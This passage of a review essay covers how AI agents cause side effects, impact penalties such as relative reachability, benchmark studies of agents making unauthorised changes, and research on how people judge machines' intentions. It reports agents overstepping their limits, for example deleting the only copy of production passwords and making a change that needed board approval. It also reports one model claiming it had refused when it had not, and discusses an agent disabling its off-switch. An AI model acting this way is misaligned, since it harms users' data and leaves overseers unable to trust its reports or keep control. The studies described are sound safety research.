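The failures in the last three rows of the table come from particular design choices, and each would cause trouble in a cloud account. The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. In a restaurant simulated by Krakovna et al., a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who will eat it. Eating sushi is irreversible, and an agent penalized for any departure from the starting state takes the dish off the belt. If the colleague decided to delete old files of her own, a cloud agent with this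 baseline would have a reason to stop her.

Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But on another board, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a difference, and the agent is penalized at every step until the vase breaks. Similarly, an agent that has renewed a website's expiring security certificate might then take the website down, because the website would have gone down without the agent.

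Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it gets the reward, and has no reason to undo the rescue. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses this baseline, partly because it ensures that doing nothing is never penalized.

An agent can also cause damage that appears only later. Suppose the cloud agent schedules a deletion for Friday. No data is lost at the time of scheduling, and on Friday the data will be deleted whether or not the agent does anything further. A penalty based on comparing single moments therefore misses the damage. Both groups deal with this by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing after the action, and comparing that with what would happen if it skipped the action too.

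Doing nothing can also cause harm, however. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving. Similarly, if a cloud agent is halfway through moving a database and stopping would corrupt the records, it would get no penalty for corrupting them in some other way.

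Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it, because an agent penalized only for losses could disable its off-switch without penalty. Once shut down, the agent can achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so disabling the switch counts as a gain in ability. Krakovna and colleagues point out the drawback that the agent is also penalized for improvements. For example, a cloud agent would be penalized for making the colleague's tests run faster.

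### Goals that miss what matters

In the cloud example, the result depends almost entirely on the auxiliary goal "rerun the colleague's tests". Without it, plan A has no penalty and plan B has a penalty of 1, so the agent takes plan A whatever the penalty's weight. But a firm that knows to list the colleague's tests can forbid deleting them instead.

Turner and colleagues' answer to this is that the goals can be random. They normally used 30 auxiliary goals, each giving a random score to every state of the board, and found that five were enough for cautious behaviour. On a tiny board, a crate stuck in a corner affects almost any goal. But in an account with thousands of files, nobody can work out how well an agent could pursue 30 random goals. Relative reachability has the same difficulty, since its exact form requires comparing every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is feasible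 only in gridworlds.

They also note that people care about some states much more than others, but the formula averages over all states equally. It treats losing a scratch file the same as losing the only copy of the test data if both losses make the same number of states unreachable.

Both measures also concern what the *agent* can do. If the cloud agent moved the test data to storage that only it could open, the penalty would be close to 0 because the agent could still rerun the tests, although the colleague would have lost her work. The penalties also cover only effects that the agent's own model predicts. If the agent has wrongly recorded the disks as empty, it will calculate no penalty for plan A. The penalties therefore can't prevent an accident caused by a false record, though they can discourage an agent from accepting damage it foresees.

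### Measuring what language-model agents change

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that research on language-model agents has mostly studied risky effects by testing finished agents, not by penalising those effects during training. Many of these tests still check only whether the agent completed the task. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) notes that its checks confirm that the requested result exists, but would miss a second record that the agent created on the way. An audit of nearly 6,000 runs found such duplicates on only 2 of 200 tasks for one agent and on none for another. The tasks were simple, though, and each unwanted change affected a single record.

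A test that looks for more than the requested result has to separate permitted changes from the rest. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. For a run $\tau$, it defines collateral damage as

$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}}).$$

$W(\tau)$ is the set of changes the agent made, including messages it sent. $A_{\text{explicit}}$ contains the changes the user authorised, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ contains a few bookkeeping changes that necessarily go with them. The backslash removes these permitted changes, leaving the changes the agent made without permission. For instance, if a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage and the agent also adds a comment to an internal ticket, the comment remains in the set.

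Eleven models attempted each task once, and 15.2% of the 2,211 runs included an unauthorised change. Among the runs that achieved the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%, but this includes runs on 45 tasks where the request was ambiguous, such as an instruction to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there were two. The agent was supposed to ask which one, so any change counted as unauthorised. These tasks also had no goal to check, so every run on them counted as a success. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change, which is a better estimate of how often checking only the result would miss one.

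The rates also varied between models, from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the models achieved the goal about equally often. The Claude and GPT models in the study are older than those in AISI's experiments, so newer ones may do better or worse. Failed runs can also leave damage, which *LegacyWorld* (2026) aims to measure in agents that operate old office software. In the study of office tasks, Kimi K2.5 failed and still changed something it shouldn't have in 7.0% of its runs.

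In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials with four coding agents. In one scenario, a user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder that contains some rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of the company's production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the file. They also count cases where an agent reads certain sensitive files without permission. Reading a file changes nothing on the disk, so comparing the folder before and after would not reveal it.

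Each scenario had two versions that differed only in whether they stated what the user had agreed to. In paired trials, Claude Code never went beyond its instructions when the statement was included, but did so in 17.1% of runs when it was left out. If the agent had wanted the extra files gone regardless of what the user thought, it should have deleted some of them in both versions. The result suggests that the agent holds back when it is told the limits but often fails to work them out for itself.

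The software around the model mattered even more. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs depending on the model, while the three more permissive products overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the software. So the model's carelessness can't fully explain a deleted file.

### Comparing the records before and after

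*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) uses a method closer to the earlier penalties. A program copies a company database before the agent starts and uses the copy as the starting-state baseline. It compares this copy with the database afterwards, ignoring entries such as timestamps that change by themselves. This works here because only the agent changes the database. In a live account, the program would also attribute the colleague's changes that afternoon to the agent.

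In one of the 20 tasks, a review board has to approve a change before it is made, so the agent should stop and wait. Agents from all six model families sometimes made the change anyway. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 12 of 16 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 5 of 32. Someone could reset the database entry afterwards, so relative reachability with $\gamma_r = 1$ would record no loss. Khurdi counts the change as irreversible because resetting the entry doesn't supply the missing approval. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how far someone can reverse them. It gives the similar example of a public message, which people who have read it may remember after it is deleted. It therefore treats reversibility as an addition to rules about authorisation and severity, not a replacement for them.

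In Khurdi's confirmatory tests, no model caused damage on every run of a task. For the 13 combinations of model and task that ever caused damage during development, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time. If the firm reruns its cloud agent once and the data survives, it has therefore learned very little about whether the agent causes damage.

Some researchers have also tried to reduce the damage. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do favours for one another, some of which harm a team that isn't present. A penalty for such harm reduced the share of granted favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. In the study of office tasks, a rule that agents must ask for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but lowered the share of goals achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points.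 As with $\lambda$ in the cloud example, somebody has to decide how much success to give up for a given gain in safety.

### Why the agent let it change

If an agent actually chooses by the formula of Turner and colleagues, the penalty can be part of the explanation. If the firm set the weight at 0.2 and the agent took plan A, then the agent predicted that it would no longer be able to rerun the tests, subtracted 2 from plan A's score for that, and still scored plan A higher, at 7 against 5.8. The data loss was a foreseen by-product, and anyone can check the numbers that led the agent to accept it.

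A language model contains no such readable calculation. An investigator can compare the account before and after the action and find a loss of 10, but that figure measures the action's effect, not how the agent decided. It would be the same whether the loss was an accident, an accepted side effect or a means to the agent's goal.

A list of changes can even suggest the wrong explanation. *InfraBench* (2026) reviewed the action logs of 515 runs by agents that repair computer infrastructure and flagged 27 risky actions, three of which destroyed files. In one case an agent wiped a machine to force it to rejoin its group after a network fault. The wipe was a means of repairing the group, but on a list of side effects it looks like carelessness.

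The list is more reliable for ruling explanations out. In one model family that Khurdi tested, the agent made the unapproved change but said it had refused. Someone reading only the transcript would look for the agent's reasons for refusing, but the database shows that it didn't refuse. The comparison can also turn up evidence against a supposed purpose. For example, if an agent is thought to have deleted servers to save money, a deleted server that cost the firm nothing is evidence against that explanation.

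## How people judge an agent's purposes and side effects

Comparing the cloud account before and after the run shows what the agent changed, but the colleague who lost her test data will also want to know why. She may find the firm's explanation convincing even if it is wrong. She may also call the loss deliberate simply because it harmed her. Psychologists have studied both tendencies, first in judgements about people and then about machines.

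### Reasons and what lies behind them

The psychologist Bertram Malle holds that people explain unintentional behaviour, such as a sneeze, by its causes. They explain an intentional action mainly by the person's reasons for it, meaning her beliefs and desires. They may also cite what gave her those reasons, such as her upbringing or job. Or they may cite enabling factors, which explain how she managed to do it but not why she wanted to.

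People could explain the cloud agent's deletion in each of these ways. Its reasons were that it wanted a lower bill and had found no sign that anyone used the servers. Those reasons may have a history, for instance that its developers rewarded large savings in training. Its account's permission to delete things was an enabling factor. Some of the argument over the Hugging Face attack was between people who cited the agents' reasons and people who cited the training behind them, and on Malle's account both can be right.

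The reasons given for an action can also make an agent look better or worse. *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* (Kopecka, Such and Luck) summarises Malle's view that desires are fairly easy to guess from an action, while beliefs are harder to guess and suggest more deliberation. "It deleted the servers because it had found no sign of use" therefore makes the agent sound more careful than "because it wanted a lower bill", though both may describe the same run. The wording matters too. A speaker who says "because nobody used them" rather than "because it thought nobody used them" endorses the agent's belief.

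### People and robots in the same kitchen

*Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) tested whether people explain robots' behaviour as they explain each other's. In the study, 90 students saw pictures of someone called Ellis in eight kitchen scenes, such as mopping the floor and burning a cake. Ellis was a woman for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how intentional each behaviour was and how plausible they found seven kinds of cause.

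The average rating for intentionality was 4.14 for the woman and 4.16 for the robot. The ratings of causes differed significantly in only 12 of the 56 combinations of behaviour and cause (the paper gives the total as 58), and most of these differences concerned goals and personality. When Ellis burned the cake, students rated a conscious goal as a slightly more plausible cause for the robot (2.3) than for the woman (1.4). Both ratings are low, but they suggest that people are slightly more likely to suspect a purpose behind a machine's mishap, perhaps because they assume that a machine does what it is programmed to do. The students saw only still pictures with captions, so we don't know whether they would give the same ratings after watching a robot burn a cake.

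*When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) found that people attributed significantly more agency to a robot that seemed to fail from lack of effort than to one that seemed unable to do the task.

None of this shows that people think a robot really has a mind. Datteri (2025) notes in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that few experiments were designed to study that question. Thellman and colleagues compare the robot to Donald Duck, whose anger we understand without believing that he exists. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) tested whether people mean such descriptions literally by letting participants say that a robot "knew" something only in a metaphorical sense. Participants were unwilling to qualify their answers this way, which is some evidence that they meant what they said, though choosing an answer in a questionnaire requires little commitment to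 it.

### Explaining a self-driving car

In their study of driving, Gyevnar and colleagues looked at both people who write explanations and people who read them. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, each with one blue car. In one, the car turns right past a building that blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians. In another, it brakes hard when a ball rolls into the road, and a child follows.

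In the first part, 54 people each watched seven of the animations and answered four questions about each. One question asked only for a description. The other three asked why the car took these actions instead of different ones to reach its goal (purpose), how the scene influenced it (mechanism), and what changes to the scene would make it act differently (counterfactual). In the second part, 382 other people rated the answers to these three questions. The table gives examples for the car that stops for pedestrians, with average quality ratings out of 5.

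| Question | A well-rated answer | A poorly rated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It acted to obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe (4.8) | It just followed the directions (2.06) |
| Mechanism | Two waiting pedestrians made it stop, and the sharp turn made it slow down (4.78) | The crossing influenced it a bit (2) |
| Counterfactual | Without pedestrians, it could have sped up at once (4.33) | It could have kept going and perhaps hit people (2.13) |

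Each rater saw one animation and 13 explanations of it. They gave each explanation separate scores from 1 to 5 for how much it concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions; other road users; and the road layout or traffic laws. They also counted the causes it mentioned and said whether it was contrastive, the study's plainer word for counterfactual. Finally, they rated how satisfying and complete it was and whether it had enough detail. These last three ratings agreed so closely that the researchers averaged them into one measure of quality. The published dataset, called HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions), contains the explanations and more than 5,000 sets of ratings.

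Answers to the purpose question scored higher than counterfactual answers, with an estimated effect of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13), but answers to the mechanism question did just as well, at 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14). Both effects are small. Raters' perceptions of each explanation, whichever question had prompted it, give stronger evidence that purpose matters. The more an explanation seemed to concern the car's goals, the higher they rated its quality, and this predicted quality better than anything else they scored. When the researchers left out one feature at a time, fit was worst without perceived purpose: the AIC, a measure of fit for which lower is better, was 14,262 without perceived purpose, 14,139 without road layout and laws, and 14,108 without other road users.

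Two features of the study call for caution. The same person rated an explanation's purpose and its quality, one after the other, so someone who liked an explanation may have rated it higher on every measure. The counterfactual question was also at a disadvantage because it asked writers how to change the scene, while raters judged whether the answers explained the car's behavior.

Of the 986 explanations, 73% combined at least two kinds. Even when the researchers asked only for a description, 38% of the answers contained phrases that the researchers counted as signs of purpose, such as "in order to". That figure may be too high because they also counted "have to", which often expresses a rule rather than a purpose.

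The researchers called the blue car self-driving for half of the writers and just a car for the other half. This made no detectable difference to the quality of the explanations or to how much purpose the raters saw in them. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people have no qualms about attributing beliefs and desires to self-driving cars. The result shows that people write about a car in much the same way whether or not it is called self-driving. It doesn't show that readers accept the same explanation equally well for a person and a machine, because the researchers always called the car self-driving in their questions to the raters.

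The car was also an animation. No driving software chose its actions, so nobody could check an explanation against what had produced them.

### Ratings and liking

Kopecka and colleagues found a similar preference with a household robot. They gave 468 people in the UK a list of 28 things the robot had done, each with one explanation. For "The robot prepared a meal", one explanation was that it was close to the usual mealtime, which is a belief. Other explanations gave a goal, combined a goal with a belief, or repeated the action. Each person rated seven explanations of each kind from 1 to 7, so each kind could total at most 49. The median totals were 42 for a goal with a belief, 38 for a belief, 36 for a goal, and 20 for repeating the action.

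This fits the cloud case, where the colleague learns little from "to cut the bill" until someone adds that the agent believed the servers were idle. But people who liked the robot rated every kind of explanation as more useful, even the kind that explained nothing. So a firm that asks its staff if an agent's explanations are useful may partly be measuring whether they like the agent.

### The Knobe effect

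Side effects raise a different problem. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Other people heard the same story, except that the programme would help the environment.

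*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs the experiment, reports that 82% of the people who heard the first story said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who heard the other story said he helped it intentionally. The experiment had 78 participants. A second experiment, with 42 participants, used stories about a lieutenant whose order also affected his soldiers' safety, and the corresponding figures were 77% and 30%.

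In both versions, the chairman aims only at profit. The guarantee test therefore gives the same result for both, since making the harm or the help certain would not change his reason to start the programme. Most people nevertheless call the harm intentional but not the help.

*Assessing the Knobe Effect* reports that researchers still disagree about what causes the Knobe effect. Knobe's original explanation, still the leading one, is that people's moral view of a side effect shapes their judgement of whether it was intended. Miller describes an alternative from Uttich and Lombrozo, who argue that someone who knowingly breaks a norm reveals more about himself than someone who happens to comply with one, because he went ahead despite a reason to stop. On this account, people are not being unfair to the chairman. Others attribute the Knobe effect to the verbs, because "helping" seems to require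 intent and "harming" doesn't.

The effect may not be universal either. *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, a study of 416 Iranian university students, tested eight harmful and eight helpful stories and did not find the asymmetry in any of them.

When the colleague says that the agent destroyed her data intentionally, she may therefore mean only that it knew about the data and went ahead, which would make the loss a foreseen by-product rather than an unauthorised means. Using another verb won't necessarily make her meaning clear, because the asymmetry persists when researchers replace "intend" with words such as "decide". It would be better to ask her a more specific question, such as whether the agent would still have deleted the servers if the data had been safe.

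The firm could also check its investigators for the effect by giving some of them a version of the trace in which the same deletion happens to remove personal data that the firm had to erase by law. If investigators call the destruction intentional in one version and accidental in the other, the difference comes from how they feel about the result.

### When a machine causes the harm

*You Did That on Purpose!* repeated the test with a human, a humanoid robot and an android, which is a robot made to look like a person. The asymmetry appeared for the human and the android but not for the humanoid robot. This suggests that looks influence judgements of intention, though looks are no evidence of what a machine intended. It is hard to say what follows for software agents, which have no body but write fluent English. *The Group Knobe Effect* found that people also attribute intentions to groups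 differently depending on whether a side effect is good or bad.

In the first study in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants considered a case in which a user asks an AI system to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI as more of a cause than the user (80.4 against 42.2), more to blame (78.4 against 45) and better able to foresee the outcome (67.9 against 38.1). The hacking was a means and not a side effect, so on any of the accounts considered so far, the AI intended it if it intended anything. The study has no version in which the user hires a person who robs the bank, so it doesn't show that people judge an AI more harshly than they would judge a person.

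*The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that an immoral act made people see more capacity for wrongdoing in whoever committed it, and that this increase was larger for a chatbot than for a human. *Guilty Artificial Minds*, however, found that people judged robots, groups and individuals much alike. What the agent knew had a large effect on blame, while the kind of agent had a small one. Oddly, people blamed robots *less* when the outcome was bad than when it was neutral. These results suggest that what an investigator reports about the agent's knowledge will influence blame more than the word "robot" will, but they don't show that people generally judge machines more harshly or more leniently than humans.

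Language models may share the bias. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found little sign of the Knobe effect in models that had only learned to predict text, but clear signs of it after further training. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had AI analysts do most of the reading and label motives in records full of harmful effects. Swapping a harmful effect for a helpful one would be a simple way to test such analysts for the bias too.

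### Whether explanations improve prediction and trust

People can like an explanation that doesn't help them. Gyevnar and colleagues did not measure accuracy or prediction, and they say it is an open question whether purpose-based explanations help people predict what a self-driving car will do.

Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne (2023) did ask people to predict the decisions of an app that judges whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. Some people read a counterfactual explanation, that with 3 units the driver would have been under the limit. Others read a causal one, that drinking 5 units had put the driver over it. People preferred the counterfactuals, the reverse of the result with the blue car, perhaps because people don't think about goals when they read a simple rule about alcohol. The counterfactuals improved people's own decisions about who was over the limit, but they did not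 improve predictions of the app's decisions more than the causal explanations did. This result is more mixed than the account by Gyevnar and colleagues, who write that counterfactuals also do more for people's predictions.

*Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems* (2020), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, reports experiments in which people's trust in a system and their preference for it did not predict how well they performed with its help.

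People can also make mistakes when they use a machine's beliefs to predict what it will do. Psychologists test children with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The children are asked where Sally will look, and the right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know about the move. *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020) reports that some adults get this wrong when a robot takes Sally's place. Someone making the same mistake would expect the cloud agent to spare the test data because the data is there, even though the agent is working from an old list that shows the disks as empty.

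Trust is worth having only if it is calibrated, meaning that people rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Suppose the agent proposes 100 deletions, 20 of which would destroy something valuable, and staff approve 85. If adding explanations raises approvals to 95, trust has gone up, but staff now approve at least 15 of the harmful deletions. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found a similar effect in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), where an AI system helped people with classification and reading tasks. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether correct or not.

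The driving study can't settle this for purposes. Raters reported whether an explanation let them judge when to trust the car, and the kind of question the explanation answered made almost no difference to their ratings. Even a strong effect would have shown only that people *felt* able to judge.

The firm could run a better test with its own agent. It could show staff a run with one of several explanations and ask them what the agent would do if plan B saved 10 or if the servers had the colleague's name on them. It could then rerun the agent with those changes and compare the results with the staff's answers.

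### For and against explaining machines by purpose

The best argument for explaining actions by their purposes is that purposes stay the same when circumstances change. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of someone driving home. If her usual road is closed, she takes another, so anyone who knows where she is going can predict that she will still get there. A list of her usual turns would not help. People will think in terms of purposes anyway, so if an explanation leaves purposes out, readers may supply their own.

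However, this advantage depends on identifying the agent's purpose correctly. Anyone watching the CoinRun agent in the standard game would say that it runs to the right to get the coin. That explanation is short and satisfying, and it predicts the agent's behavior on every level until someone moves the coin. A wrong explanation of the agent's mechanism might fail there too, but a wrong explanation of its purpose is worse in one respect, because people expect it to keep working in unfamiliar situations.

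Describing an agent's purposes can also imply more about the agent than is true. Thellman and colleagues describe research by Malle and Knobe suggesting that people call an action intentional only if they see a desire, a belief, an intention, skill, and awareness of what one is doing. So a colleague who hears that the agent deleted her data on purpose will probably assume that it knew it was doing so, and perhaps that telling it off would make it more careful next time. But the evidence may support only the claim that the agent would have chosen plan B if plan B had saved more.

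Gyevnar and colleagues warn that companies could exploit this. After a crash, a manufacturer might describe what the car wanted and decided, drawing attention away from the people who designed it. The bank-hacking study makes the worry plausible, since people blamed the AI far more than its user, although the comparison did not include a developer. The car's goal may be part of a true explanation, but so are the history behind that goal and the permissions that let the car act on it, both of which the company controls.
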